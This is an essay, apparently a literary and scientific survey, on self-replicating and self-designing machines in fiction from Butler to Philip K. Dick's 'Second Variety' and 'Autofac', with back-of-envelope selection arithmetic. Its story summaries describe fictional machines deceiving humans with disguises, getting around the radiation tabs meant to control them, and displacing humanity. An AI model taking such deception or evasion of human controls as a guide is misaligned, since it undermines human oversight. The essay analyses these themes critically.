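# Machines that evolve beyond human design in twentieth-century fiction and futurology

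## What machines need in order to evolve, and the idea before 1950

From the 1950s to the 1990s, novelists, essayists and scientists described machines that build copies of themselves, change from one copy to the next, and eventually become something nobody designed. The American novelist Philip K. Dick wrote about weapons that manufacture their own successors. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a swarm of tiny machines left over from a war among machines. Astronomers argued over whether self-copying spacecraft should have filled the galaxy by now. Engineers worried about gray goo, a hypothetical disaster in which microscopic replicators consume the living world. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to succeed the human species.

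The word "evolution" is common in this literature and refers to at least two different processes. In one, machines copy themselves imperfectly and the versions that copy best crowd out the rest. In the other, an intelligent machine designs and builds a better one. The two processes have different requirements and run at very different speeds, and a story that is sound about one may be badly wrong about the other.

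### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme of natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ, those differences affect how many offspring they leave, and parents that leave more offspring than others tend to have offspring that do the same. The population changes as long as all three hold.

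These principles aren't limited to living things. Lewontin pointed out that they require no particular mechanism of inheritance, only a correlation between parent and offspring. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are already under selection if one divides faster. One of his examples is the RNA that Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put in a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which were copied faster than the original. With a chemical that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, a mutant that starts as 1% of the mixture makes up half of it in about 26 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its environment.

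The same arithmetic works for machines. Take a population of self-replicators, machines that build working copies of themselves from materials in their surroundings. Suppose an ordinary machine leaves on average 1.0 machines per cycle, so that it just replaces itself, while a variant leaves 1.1. Variants begin at 1% of the population, or 1 for every 99 ordinary machines. Each cycle multiplies that ratio by 1.1, so after n cycles it stands at 1.1^n / 99, and the variants reach half the population when

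1.1^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The variants' share grows slowly at first, to 2.6% after 10 cycles and 9% after 24. Growth then speeds up, and the share reaches half after 48 cycles and 99% after another 48. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, reaching half takes about 460 cycles.

Suppose instead that machines make extra copies because of lucky assembly, which they can't pass on. In every new batch, 1% of machines are lucky, whatever their parents were like. The lucky machines still leave more offspring, but their offspring are no luckier than any others, so the share is 1% at both cycle 48 and cycle 4,800.

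The calculation also leaves out accidents. A new variant starts as one machine, which may be destroyed before it can copy itself. If the number of surviving copies per machine varies randomly around its average, following a Poisson distribution, a lone variant with the 1.1 advantage has about an 82% chance of its line eventually dying out. Selection therefore needs many machines, many cycles, and the same sort of improvement arising more than once.

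### Mutation, breeding and self-design

Lewontin's principles do not specify where the differences come from. In the simplest Darwinian case they come from mutation, an unplanned change in a machine's instructions that its copies inherit. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect. The few helpful ones spread because the machines carrying them leave more surviving copies, without any intelligence choosing them.

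In deliberate breeding, machines still inherit traits, but a person chooses which machines to copy. An engineer might build a hundred random variants, test them and copy the best five, much as a farmer breeds from the best bulls. The machines then improve at whatever the engineer tests for, which may not help them survive anywhere else.

In self-design, unlike evolution, a machine plans a better successor and builds it. This takes a machine clever enough to understand how machines like itself work, but not a population or thousands of failures. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike systems in software and hardware), list some cases between evolution and self-design in *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of their history *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020). For example, a parent machine might make a directed change to its offspring's instructions,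 or copy everything it has learned straight into its offspring's memory, which no animal can do.

The processes can also mix. If self-designing machines produce thousands of rival models that then fight over metal, natural selection acts on the designs even though each one was planned. It therefore helps to ask two separate questions of any story, where the differences between machines come from and what decides which of them last.

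In their opening chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, Taylor and Dorin classify self-replicators by purpose. A "standard-replicator" makes faithful copies of itself. An "evo-replicator" makes copies that inherit its traits with some variation, so that the line can adapt and acquire abilities its designers never gave it. A "maker-replicator" is a factory that can produce other goods as well as more factories. People who work on maker-replicators mostly see evolution as a danger to prevent, since a factory that evolves may stop making what its owners want. But a maker-replicator that makes copying errors is also an evo-replicator, even if its owners did not intend it, provided some of the errors help it to multiply.

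### Von Neumann's automaton

By 1948 the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann had worked out, on paper, how a machine could reproduce and pass on changes. Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality* that he was interested in self-copying as a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard scientific problems, since he had noticed that living things sometimes have descendants more complex than themselves. He excluded crystals, which also make more of themselves, because the reproduction that interested him had to include "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations".

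The obvious difficulty is a regress. A machine that builds from a plan needs a plan of itself. If the plan is one of its parts, the plan has to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann escaped by using one plan twice, in two different ways. His machine has a constructor, which can read a coded description of any machine and build it from parts lying around; a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it; a controller, which runs the other two; and a tape that carries the description. Reproduction then goes like this:

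1. The controller gives the tape to the constructor, which reads it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine has no tape yet.
2. The controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

The tape describes the constructor, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the tape, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. To make the machine do something useful besides reproduce, its designer adds another device, D, and describes it on the tape.

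A random error in the part of the tape that describes D is a mutation. The constructor builds a daughter with an altered D, and the copier gives it a copy of the altered tape, so its own daughters have the altered D too. An error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller is more likely to produce a daughter that cannot reproduce.

In von Neumann's scheme, damage to a machine's body is usually not inherited. If a machine bends an arm, its tape still describes a straight one, so its daughters have straight arms. A machine that reproduced by inspecting and copying its own body would pass on the bent arm and any other damage, and Taylor and Dorin report doubts about how reliable such designs could be. Damage to the copier in von Neumann's scheme can be an exception, because it may cause errors in the daughter's tape, and those errors are heritable.

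Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions to carry out and as text to copy. The biologist Sydney Brenner thought the separation of description from constructor was far from trivial. In a passage quoted in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he noted that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had got it wrong as late as 1944, when he took chromosomes to be both the plan and the builder.

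In Taylor and Dorin's terms, the design is an "evo-maker-replicator" because it can build other things and can also evolve. Von Neumann said nothing about fuel, gave the machine no means of repair, and assumed a supply of ready-made parts. His argument shows only that a machine can have a more complex descendant, not that random errors on a tape will often produce one. Before he died in 1957, he had worked out only one version in detail, a pattern on a grid of squares. A single machine with its tape took up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. The first working version, somewhat simplified, appeared in Pesavento (1995), *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

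The mathematician John Kemeny made the idea widely known with a 1955 article in *Scientific American*, which Fred Stahl read at sixteen. Taylor (2024), in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"*, reports that by February 1960 Stahl, then a student in Detroit, had programmed a small world of 1,350 memory words on an IBM 650. Programs in it moved about, "ate" what they met and copied themselves, sometimes with errors. The first program produced a second, which ate its parent's next offspring before the parent had finished it and later killed the parent. The experiment ended there because the second program was a mutant that could not reproduce.

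Stahl had supplied reproduction, mutation and a fight for survival, but the population died out. Taylor suspects that a lower mutation rate might have saved it. Copying errors supply the variation that evolution needs, but above a certain rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve the instructions.

### From Butler to the pulp magazines

The idea that machines might evolve is 85 years older than von Neumann's design. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed a letter entitled *Darwin Among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, a young Englishman working in New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom beside the animal and the vegetable, with its own useless leftover organs and its own lines of descent, such as that of the watch from the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century.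 He wrote that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays in nature, which amounts to breeding. He was less clear about reproduction, saying at one point that the birth of machines would always remain in human hands, and a little later that they might yet develop reproductive organs because people wanted them to. Either way, he wrote, "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and he ended with a call to destroy every machine in existence. It is hard to say how seriously he meant it.

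Butler went further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), arguing that machines already reproduce as a group, since other machines make nearly all of them, much as some plants need bees to reproduce (Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*). He also takes a darker view of people as breeders. In his account, they improve machines for profit, and the machines thrive by preying on that preference for material gain. Owners choose individual machines without anyone choosing the overall result, which puts Butler's market somewhere between breeding and natural selection.

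One Victorian, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, did describe the full Darwinian mechanism, including all three of Lewontin's conditions. Around 1867 he told a Cambridge debating club about an imaginary machine that learns by means of wheels and connecting bands. It might make others like itself, he said, and these "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances". Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Marshall's paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anybody's fiction.

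The early twentieth-century stories mostly describe copying without mutation. In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), by the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy, six or seven machines together assemble each new one and check every part for faults, which would leave no variation for selection to work on. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", comes closer to von Neumann in that the instructions for making robots exist apart from their bodies. The robots are made of artificial flesh in a factory staffed largely by robots, and the factory's human managers keep the formula for the living material in a safe. When the robots revolt, the formula is all the last humans have to bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. In *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Taylor and Dorin compare the formula to the robots' DNA. The comparison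 only partly fits, because a single document in a safe doesn't vary. The change that sets off the revolt, robots feeling pain and irritation, comes from a human scientist's deliberate experiments.

Machines that design themselves arrived with the American pulp magazines. *Automata*, by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, ran in *Weird Tales* in 1929. HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots* (2010) places the first of the story's three episodes in the present or near future, where a scientist addresses the British Association for the Advancement of Science. By the far future, the machines no longer need people to service them. They reproduce and design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Wright presents this as the next stage of evolution. As in Butler, people could have escaped only by wrecking the world's machinery in time.

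John W. Campbell, who became one of the most influential editors in science fiction, depicted machines evolving in *The Last Evolution* (1932). Invaders from another star kill people with a ray that leaves machines unharmed. Earth's machines pool six centuries of research and in a day build a new kind of brain, F-1. F-1 talks with a human scientist about the hydrogen atom, then burns out its own generators constructing F-2, a smaller machine that draws on a greater source of energy. F-2 judges that F-1 isn't worth repairing ("my type is better"), dissolves it, and builds a third machine to act as ruler. Each type consists of a single machine, and none arises from a copying error. The scientist has already pointed out that machines can change themselves overnight, while people need thousands of years. The last machine in the line defeats the invaders, but by then no humans are left.

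Campbell returned to the idea in *The Machine* (1935), in which the people of another planet set a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. It succeeds, and looks after them so thoroughly that they become helpless, so it leaves for their own good. Taylor adds Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (1926), in which an artificial brain builds giants to serve it and deliberately makes them too weak to rebel. Taylor also includes Henry Hasse's *He Who Shrank* (1936), in which a machine secretly improves itself until it can direct the building of others, and its kind takes over a planet.

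That makes five stories in about ten years in which machines plan other machines. None of the pre-1950 pulp stories that Taylor and Dorin describe clearly depends on random copying errors. The closest is Robert Moore Williams's *Robots Return* (1938), whose robots have "evolved" over thousands of years on a distant world by unstated means. Taylor and Dorin's survey is incomplete, since they searched mainly in English and Taylor was still finding stories after their book came out, but the stories they describe show a clear imbalance toward deliberate design.

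It is not very surprising that early fiction favoured machines that design their successors over machines that evolve by mutation. Mutation needs a large population and many generations, which are hard to fit into a short story, whereas a machine can design its successor in a single scene. Perhaps it also mattered that before von Neumann few people had any picture of where in a machine a heritable error would occur. His design did not change the fiction at once. Dick's "Second Variety", which Taylor and Dorin consider the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction, appeared in 1953, two years before Kemeny's article, and its robots too come to design their own offspring.

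## Weapons that design their successors in Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety"

Dick's (1953) *Second Variety* describes weapons that develop from clumsy metal balls into convincing imitations of people in about a year. The story is set in the sixth year of a war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations, which in practice means the Americans and their allies. Bombs have reduced most of Europe and North America to ash. The governments of the American bloc have fled to a base under the Moon's surface, leaving scattered troops in bunkers. The Soviet army has almost won when the first of the weapons, called "claws," crawl out of the ground.

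An ordinary claw is a metal sphere on treads, with two spinning blades. It senses the warmth of a living body, climbs it and attacks the throat. If one gets into a bunker when somebody raises the lid, others follow it in.

### How the army loses control

Engineers make the early improvements. The first claws are so slow that Soviet soldiers destroy them almost as fast as they appear, so technicians on the Moon rework the designs. Soon there are faster and bigger claws, including some with feelers and some that jump or fly. Automatic factories that once made atomic projectiles build them deep underground behind the Soviet lines. People stay well away from these factories because they are too dangerous to approach.

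Later the claws start repairing themselves, and then types appear that no officer has ordered or seen. Major Joseph Hendricks, who commands a forward bunker, is crossing the ash when he passes a squat robot with waving arms. He doesn't recognise it, and reflects that he has been meeting more and more unfamiliar types. He dislikes the claws but walks on, because they seem to have won the war.

His men have a standard answer to doubts of this kind. "If we hadn't invented them, the Ivans would have," one of them tells him, meaning the Russians, and a corporal has said nearly the same thing earlier. Dick gives no sign that Soviet engineers were working on anything similar. Even if they were, the excuse only justifies building the claws. It doesn't explain why the army left the factories unsupervised. The army did that because the factories were dangerous to visit and the results were good. Nobody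 in the story decides to let the factories design weapons. The critic Darko Suvin (1975), in *P.K. Dick's Opus*, lists "Second Variety" among Dick's stories about Cold War politics and "paranoiac militarism". The soldiers' excuse is a good example, because each side's fear of the other makes it seem pointless to ask whether the weapon is a good idea.

The Soviet command is the first to learn that the claws have begun to produce new designs on their own. It sends a runner to ask for a meeting. The claws kill him, and Hendricks goes to the Soviet lines in response. There he meets three survivors, the Polish conscript Rudi Maxer, the Austrian conscript Klaus Epstein, and a young woman named Tasso. Rudi tells him that the Russians found out about the new designs about a week ago.

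One safeguard should still protect Hendricks. Every UN soldier wears a metal band, or tab, on his wrist that gives off short, hard radiation. The radiation disables any claw that comes close, and the claw recovers when the wearer moves away. The tab doesn't identify which side the wearer is on, and claws will attack a UN soldier who loses his tab as readily as they attack a Russian.

The new varieties have a lead lining, so the tabs' radiation no longer stops them. Klaus describes the lining as a way around the tabs. This is plausible, because the factory's job is to produce machines that reach people, and tabs, like bunker lids, get in the way. But the battlefield is also full of radioactive pools, so the factory could have added the lead to protect delicate circuits and defeated the tabs unintentionally.

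Hendricks returns to his own bunker expecting his tab to keep him safe. The older claws do stop around him, but the machines that then rush up the bunker steps are a newer kind that the tab does not stop.

Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Second Variety*, a short exhibition text, describes the story as a cautionary tale about machines that "exceed their programmed limits". That description fits the tabs, which were the only limit that had directed the claws against one side. It fits the machines' purpose less well, since Rudi and Tasso both insist that the claws are doing exactly what the Americans built them to do, which is to find living people and kill them.

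### Four disguises

The survivors know of two new varieties and suspect another, because the metal plates from wrecked machines are marked I and III, but there are at least four. Each gets people to do something they would never do for a metal sphere.

The First Variety is the Wounded Soldier, a towering man with one leg, a crutch and an arm in a sling. Wounded Soldiers begged to enter the bunkers, and the Soviet troops, who were watching for machines, let them in. The whole north wing of the Soviet line fell before anybody understood why.

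The Third Variety is David, a machine that looks like a thin boy with a teddy bear. Hendricks meets one in ruins on his way to the Soviet lines. It asks to come with him, and he agrees, despite worrying that two people are an easier target. It plans to follow him into a bunker and let other machines in. As Klaus later explains, "Soldiers are suckers for children." Klaus and Rudi blow the David apart, and wheels and relays roll out onto the ash.

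Klaus is himself a machine. His variety imitates a comrade, and he gains trust by joining in the hunt for disguised machines. He accuses Rudi of being the missing Second Variety and shoots him, but the remains are flesh and bone. Hendricks attributes the killing to fear and refuses to let Tasso shoot Klaus. She shoots him the next day, and gears fly out of him. Hendricks learns that Klaus belonged to a fourth variety only later, when he is alone with the wreck and reads its plate.

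That leaves Tasso as the Second Variety. She lives in a cellar about half a mile from the Soviet bunker, and soldiers slip away to visit her. She makes Hendricks grateful to her and dependent on her. She drags him away from the fighting, makes him coffee, and tells him they will both die unless he can think of a way out. Injured and confused, he remembers a hidden rocket that will carry one person to the Moon Base. He gives her the signals she needs to land there, hoping she'll send help. He learns what she is when several more Tassos come towards him across the ash.

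The imitations are uneven, but people explain away the faults. When David refuses bread and mutton, Hendricks supposes that he is a mutant used to special food. When David shows no expression, Hendricks remembers how withdrawn the surviving children are. SFF Remembrance, a review blog, also says that isolation would account for most of the boy's odd behaviour. A missing leg would likewise explain a machine's clumsy walk, though nobody in the story mentions it. When Hendricks radios his bunker and asks for Scott and then Leone, the same thin metallic voice claims to be each in turn.

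Tasso smokes, drinks coffee, jokes and bargains, and she is a far more convincing imitation of a human than David, whose variety number is higher. If the numbers give the order in which the varieties appeared, Klaus is wrong to claim that each kind was better than the last. But the numbers could instead refer to the factories.

### Selection or design

Biologists call this sort of deception aggressive mimicry, in which a predator imitates something its prey wants. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of other species as those males' own females would, then eat the males that come. Nobody has to plan this, because a female whose flash fools more males eats better and lays more eggs, and her daughters tend to flash as she did.

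Factories make the Davids, so a David that enters a bunker and kills the people inside does not add to the number of Davids. Factories copy designs, and success in the field can favour a design only if information about that success reaches the factory. The story therefore meets Lewontin's conditions for selection only in part. The varieties differ, and some are better than others at entering bunkers, but Dick never explains how entering a bunker leads to more machines of the same type.

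Dick does leave some possibilities open. In the opening scene the claws saw up the dead runner and carry the pieces away, and a soldier has heard of a large claw that came back with remains after killing a platoon. Human bodies would help a factory learn to imitate people. The machines in Hendricks's bunker can also use a radio. Dick doesn't connect any of this with the factories, and no character ever goes inside one. Suvin points out that Dick usually tells a story from one character's point of view at a time, which limits what the reader learns. Here that character is nearly always Hendricks, who knows little about his own side's weapons.

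How the machines inherit their designs is just as unclear. Since all the machines of one variety look the same, each factory presumably keeps a plan and works from it. Tasso jokes that the Davids are "perfect socialism" because any one could replace any other. This uniformity also means that natural selection could not act within a variety, since no David would have a trait that made it better than the others at getting into bunkers.

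The only theory of heredity mentioned in "Second Variety" is Trofim Lysenko's. Klaus sees a lizard exactly the colour of the ash and says that it proves Lysenko right. Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and taught that living things pass on changes caused by their surroundings. The lizard does not prove this, since birds eating the more visible lizards would have produced the same result. The theory would fit the claws much better. If a factory alters the design of each batch according to what happened to the last, the machines do inherit the effects of their predecessors' experience. Klaus is himself a product of that process, and Dick may have intended his remark as a joke.

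The speed of the change also suggests planning. The army has had claws for almost a year. In the earlier calculation, the variant with a 10% advantage needed 48 cycles to reach half the population. To fit that into a year, the factories would have to replace the entire population about every seven and a half days, and this would establish only one of the many modest improvements needed to make a machine that can pass for a lonely child.

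The human-looking claws are also hard to explain by small steps. As Klaus says, soldiers could pick off the early claws as soon as they saw them. They would also shoot a sphere with a rough face, because it would still obviously be a machine. Mutation and selection can produce a complicated design if each stage is of some use, but most of the stages between a metal ball and a boy with a teddy bear look useless or worse, and a designer can skip them. Perhaps a crude human outline would fool somebody at a distance in bad light, which would give selection a place to start, but a factory that can work out what soldiers pity would arrive at the boy much sooner.

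The machines mostly design themselves, and the war determines which designs are worth keeping. Taylor and Dorin similarly group Dick with Wright and Campbell as writers who use self-design to speed up the evolution of machines. The soldiers still have some influence on the result. Once the Russians have identified the Wounded Soldier, their commissars hand out photographs of it, which makes the disguise less effective and puts pressure on the factories to develop another. This arms race is very unequal, because the humans can respond to a new disguise only after it has worked at least once.

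The photographs also show a weakness in mass production. People might pity one wounded man beside a path, but they would recognize two identical ones as machines. The same is true of the Davids and, at the end, the Tassos. Each additional copy of a face makes the others less convincing, so several varieties in small numbers should deceive more people than one variety in large numbers. A more capable factory would give every machine a different face. Dick's factories don't, perhaps because he needed the duplicates for his plot twists.

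### The bomb

When the Davids pour out of Hendricks's bunker, Tasso throws a small bomb that destroys most of them, along with some Wounded Soldiers. She tells him that "we" designed it, and he takes her to mean the Russians. At the end, a row of Tassos approaches him, each with the same bomb on her belt, and he concludes that her own factory made it to destroy the other varieties. His last thought is that the machines have already begun to make weapons to use against each other, and it cheers him a little.

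The argument seems to be that the varieties should end up fighting each other as humans become scarce. According to Tasso there is "little communication between the varieties", and each comes from a different factory, but they all hunt humans. Few are left even at the start of the story, when an officer watches the claws swarm over a dead Russian and remarks, "Not much game for them any more."

Predators often gain by fighting their rivals, because they live on what they kill. A lion that drives off hyenas has more to eat. The claws don't eat anybody, and Dick doesn't suggest that a factory receives metal or power for its kills. Whether the factories have any reason to fight depends on their exact purpose. Suppose that 100 people are left and two equally good factories are hunting them. If each factory's purpose is to kill as many people as it can with its own machines, it can expect to kill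 50 while the other is running and 100 if it destroys the other first, so it makes sense to build a bomb. If its purpose is for people to be dead, no matter which factory kills them, the total is 100 either way, and a bomb would waste metal and destroy machines that were helping.

The characters describe the claws' purpose as finding and destroying life, and nobody says that it matters which claw does so. Separate factories and a shared target therefore aren't enough to explain the rivalry between the machines. The factories might also be short of the same raw materials, as they are in Dick's later story "Autofac", or the machines might mistake one another for people.

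The second possibility has some support in the text. The varieties are good enough to fool human beings, they come from factories that hardly communicate, and the old claws hunt by warmth. During the fight at the bunker, ordinary claws surround Klaus, who has to shoot his way out. If they mistook him for a man, his factory was losing machines to its neighbours because the disguises were so good, and it would have a reason to arm its machines. Tasso fits less well, because her hand is cold when she touches Hendricks's forehead, and it is hard to see why a heat-seeking claw would attack her.

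Other details count against a war among the machines. Davids and Wounded Soldiers share the captured bunker and leave it together. In the last scene, a group of Davids, a Wounded Soldier and two Tassos cross the ash towards Hendricks without harming one another, shortly after a Tasso has blown up a crowd of the other two kinds. If the numerals on the plates number the varieties, somebody or something is also keeping a common list, and the factories share more information than Tasso admits. Her account is unreliable anyway, because she gives it while trying to pass for a human woman.

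The bomb also has a simpler use, which is to win Hendricks's trust. When Tasso destroys the Davids with it, he becomes convinced that she is human and leads her to the ship. It would make sense for factories that were working together to sacrifice a few dozen Davids for the position of the Moon Base, where the governments and all their people are. Hendricks is guessing about the bomb's purpose while he waits to die, and he has guessed wrong about nearly everything else.

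### "Jon's World" and *Screamers*

Dick still seems to have meant the guess to be right. In October 1952, his agent received the manuscript of a sequel, "Jon's World", eighteen days after that of "Second Variety". The sequel appeared in an anthology in 1954. According to the plot summary in The World Dick Made's *Jon's World*, the claws drove most of the human race to the Moon, then fought and destroyed themselves. Years later, two men travel back in time to take the papers of Schonerman, the scientist behind the claws' artificial brain, because they want robot workers to rebuild the Earth. They accidentally kill him and return to a peaceful present in which nobody built the claws. This undercuts the soldiers' excuse, because the Russians don't invent the claws either after the American scientist dies.

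The film *Screamers* (1995), directed by Christian Duguay, moves the war to a mining planet in 2078. Unlike Dick's tabs, the film's tabs hide the wearer's heartbeat from the machines, but a newer type learns to detect the wearer anyway. The film keeps the boy with the bear and the woman who turns out to be a machine, but changes the conflict between the machines at the end. When a second copy of the woman arrives, the first fights it to protect the hero, and tells him as she dies that she loves him. The two machines are the same model, so their rivalry no longer has anything to do with separate factories. The hero leaves for Earth with the teddy bear on board, and the bear begins to move in the last shot.

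## Factories that fight over raw materials in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac"

The factories in Dick's "Autofac", which *Galaxy Science Fiction* printed in November 1955, fight because metal is short. That is a plainer reason than he gave in "Second Variety", which never quite explains why one factory should make war on another. "Autofac", which Fandom's *Autofac (short story)* reproduces, takes place after a nuclear war called the Total Global Conflict. Early in the war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics had a worldwide network of automatic factories, or autofacs, mostly underground, supplying the population. The Institute never passed on its knowledge of the controls, and the survivors can't tell the factories to stop.

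The factories' driverless trucks still bring the settlements food, clothing, razor blades and microscopes, so nobody there goes short. The survivors object that they have no say in how the network runs and that it is stripping the planet. It has already used up half a dozen basic minerals. O'Neill, a visitor from the Chicago area who knows more about the system than anyone else, explains that each factory keeps to its own territory but the network as a whole has no limit. The Institute also put the network's needs ahead of people's.

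### A complaint about milk

O'Neill and two men from the Kansas City settlement, Perine and Morrison, first have to make contact with the factory. They smash a delivery, but the truck radios the factory and unloads an identical replacement. They load the second delivery back onto the truck, which tips the cartons off as fast as they can lift them. Then they drink some milk, spit it out and curse. This works because the system has a procedure for defective goods, and the truck ejects a form with a box for each kind of defect.

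O'Neill realises that ticking "sour" or "contaminated" would only lead to a laboratory test, which the milk would pass. He has Morrison write in the blank space that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word is nonsense, so no test can settle the complaint, and the factory sends a talking machine to collect more information.

O'Neill tells this representative that "pizzled" describes a product made when nobody needs it. The machine replies that people need milk, that there are no cows, and that the network controls all the equipment for making a substitute. When he asks it to shut the network down, it says the network stops once its production merely duplicates outside production. The network's sampling has found no outside production, so it continues.

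Morrison calls this rule a word game that the Institute rigged. It was probably sensible in wartime, since a factory that stopped feeding a town too early would starve it. The designers' mistake was to leave no way for outside production to begin. As Perine points out, people can't find another source of milk while the network has all the machinery. O'Neill and Morrison later fly over a group who live too far from any factory to get deliveries. They grow vegetables and keep chickens in the ruins of their town but are still starving, which shows how hard it is to replace the network without its machines.

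The settlers beat the representative to pieces. A repair team collects the parts, and an identical machine comes in and tells the settlers that raw materials are dangerously low. O'Neill wonders aloud what the network is lowest on and what it would fight for.

### The pile of tungsten

O'Neill's second plan assumes that two factories might fight if they both ran out of the same material. This looks unlikely at first, when he and Morrison watch from a helicopter as a search party from one factory crosses a line of ore carts from another and the machines ignore each other. O'Neill thinks they are probably looking for different materials.

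He therefore needs to find out what each factory lacks. The settlements use their records of unfilled orders to work backwards from the missing goods to the missing elements, which is risky because any complex product contains several elements. They find that Detroit and Pittsburgh have both run short of tungsten, and that the two factories' machines overlap in at least one area. People strip the metal from cutting tools, switches, magnets and surgical instruments and pile it up at a spot equally far from both factories.

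A Pittsburgh search machine finds the pile and summons others. Ten minutes later, carts begin to haul the tungsten away. They have nearly finished when a machine from Detroit rams the leading cart at full speed. Both factories send more machines, then weapons. By the time the men get home, the Kansas City factory has suspended all deliveries, and O'Neill says that Detroit and Pittsburgh are gathering allies.

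After thirteen months of war, the Kansas City factory is badly damaged and has shown no sign of activity for four days. Then a single battered ore cart slowly returns with some scraps of metal, while a flying bomb from San Francisco circles above. The factory opens its entrance for the cart, and the bomb follows it inside and explodes. Like O'Neill's trick, the attack depends on a factory's response to scarce metal.

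### A fixed goal and a shrinking supply

The factories fight without acquiring a new purpose. They gather materials and make things throughout the story, but the supply of materials has changed. At the tungsten pile, Dick describes them as acting "in the grip of inflexible directives".

A factory's output depends on whichever material runs out first. Suppose Detroit has enough steel for 10,000 drills but enough tungsten for only 200. It can make 200 drills, and only more tungsten would raise that number. If a pile contains tungsten for another 100 drills, Detroit can make 50 more by splitting it evenly with Pittsburgh or 100 more by taking all of it. The machines it loses in the fight may be mostly steel, which it has in abundance, so Detroit can gain more from a small battle than it loses.

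This also explains why the same machines were peaceful before. The factories had always competed, because every ton one of them mined left a ton less on the planet, but their territories kept them apart. The pile concentrated a scarce material where two factories could reach it at once. Animals, similarly, are more likely to fight over food when it lies in one patch than when it is spread over a wide area.

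The war's spread across the country is harder to explain. Dick doesn't say why factories with no stake in the pile joined in. The fighting must soon have destroyed far more material than the pile contained, and a network that counted its losses as a whole would have split the tungsten. Building weapons may have used up other metals and created new shortages, giving neighbouring factories a further reason to fight. Removing a neighbour would also have freed its entire territory for mining.

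The war harms the settlers, whom the factories were meant to serve. Their deliveries stop, and within a year they are growing ragged wheat with handmade tools. This happens because the Institute put the network's supplies first.

### The metal seeds

After the bomb, O'Neill and Morrison climb down through the wrecked levels of the Kansas City factory, looking for machinery to salvage. They feel a vibration beneath what they took for the bottom. They cut through the floor and glimpse a sealed, brightly lit chamber with a working assembly line before a machine welds the hole shut. The line's products travel through a tube to a nozzle in the rocks a quarter of a mile from the factory. Every few moments the nozzle shoots a pellet into the sky, then changes its angle.

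One pellet has hit the mountainside and split open. Moving bits of metal, "smaller than ants, smaller than pins", have come out of it and are assembling a small rectangle of steel. Another pellet, further along, has built enough for O'Neill to recognise a miniature copy of the demolished factory.

Many organisms also send out offspring when conditions at home get worse. Aphids on a healthy, uncrowded plant bear mostly wingless daughters, which stay and feed. When the plant is crowded or failing, the same mothers bear winged daughters that fly elsewhere. Cellular slime moulds live as separate amoebae while they have bacteria to eat. When the bacteria run out, thousands of amoebae gather into a stalk with spores at the top, and roughly a fifth die forming the stalk. The autofac resembles the slime mould more closely, since most of the factory is dead and the rest is making spores.

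An aphid that bears winged daughters is following a rule that natural selection built into its ancestors, not evolving during its own lifetime. The autofac has no such ancestors, as no earlier scene shows a factory building another factory. If it has a rule for scattering seeds, either the Institute programmed that rule or the factory worked it out during the war.

The Institute is a plausible source of the machinery that can unpack itself into a factory. Anyone designing factories for a nuclear war would expect to lose some, and when O'Neill finds the sealed level, his first thought is that it was "set to continue after the rest is gone". Such machinery would also be very hard to invent in thirteen months under bombardment.

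The factories in "Autofac" had been inventing things. When O'Neill short-circuited the fence around the Chicago factory, it built a better one. During the war, the factories produced bombs more powerful than any people had used, and burrowing weapons that destroyed the lower levels of rival factories. They also began dividing themselves into independent sections, so that a surviving section could rebuild the rest. A seed that rebuilds the factory somewhere else extends this method. The representative said that it was incapable of conceptual thought, but it was describing itself, and the factory that built it may not have the same limits.

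Dick leaves the question open, but either way the story shows reproduction, not evolution by natural selection. The pellets land in different places, but offspring don't inherit a lucky landing, and the only finished structure O'Neill sees looks like its parent. He remarks that "we're back where we started from".

Selection could begin with the seeds, though. Suppose only five of twenty factories scatter them, and the war destroys all twenty. Every factory in the next generation would then descend from those five and, if the seeds carry complete instructions, could scatter seeds too. Further change would require differences among the copies. Even rare differences could matter, because a nozzle that fires every ten seconds releases 8,640 pellets a day.

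The new factories might also fight sooner than the old ones. The first network prevented conflict by giving each factory its own territory, but the nozzle scatters pellets at random, so ten could land on the same scrap heap. The settlers now grow their own wheat and make their own clothes, which is the outside production that the shutdown rule required. If the seeds carry that rule, the new factories might not make those goods, although Dick doesn't pursue the possibility.

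Taylor and Dorin write that the story ends with a vision of seeds being launched into space, but in the text O'Neill only wonders whether "some of them are geared to escape velocity". The damaged pellet can't have been one of those, because its contents were still able to work after it hit solid rock. At escape velocity, 11.2 kilometres a second, an object carries about fifteen times the energy of the same mass of TNT.

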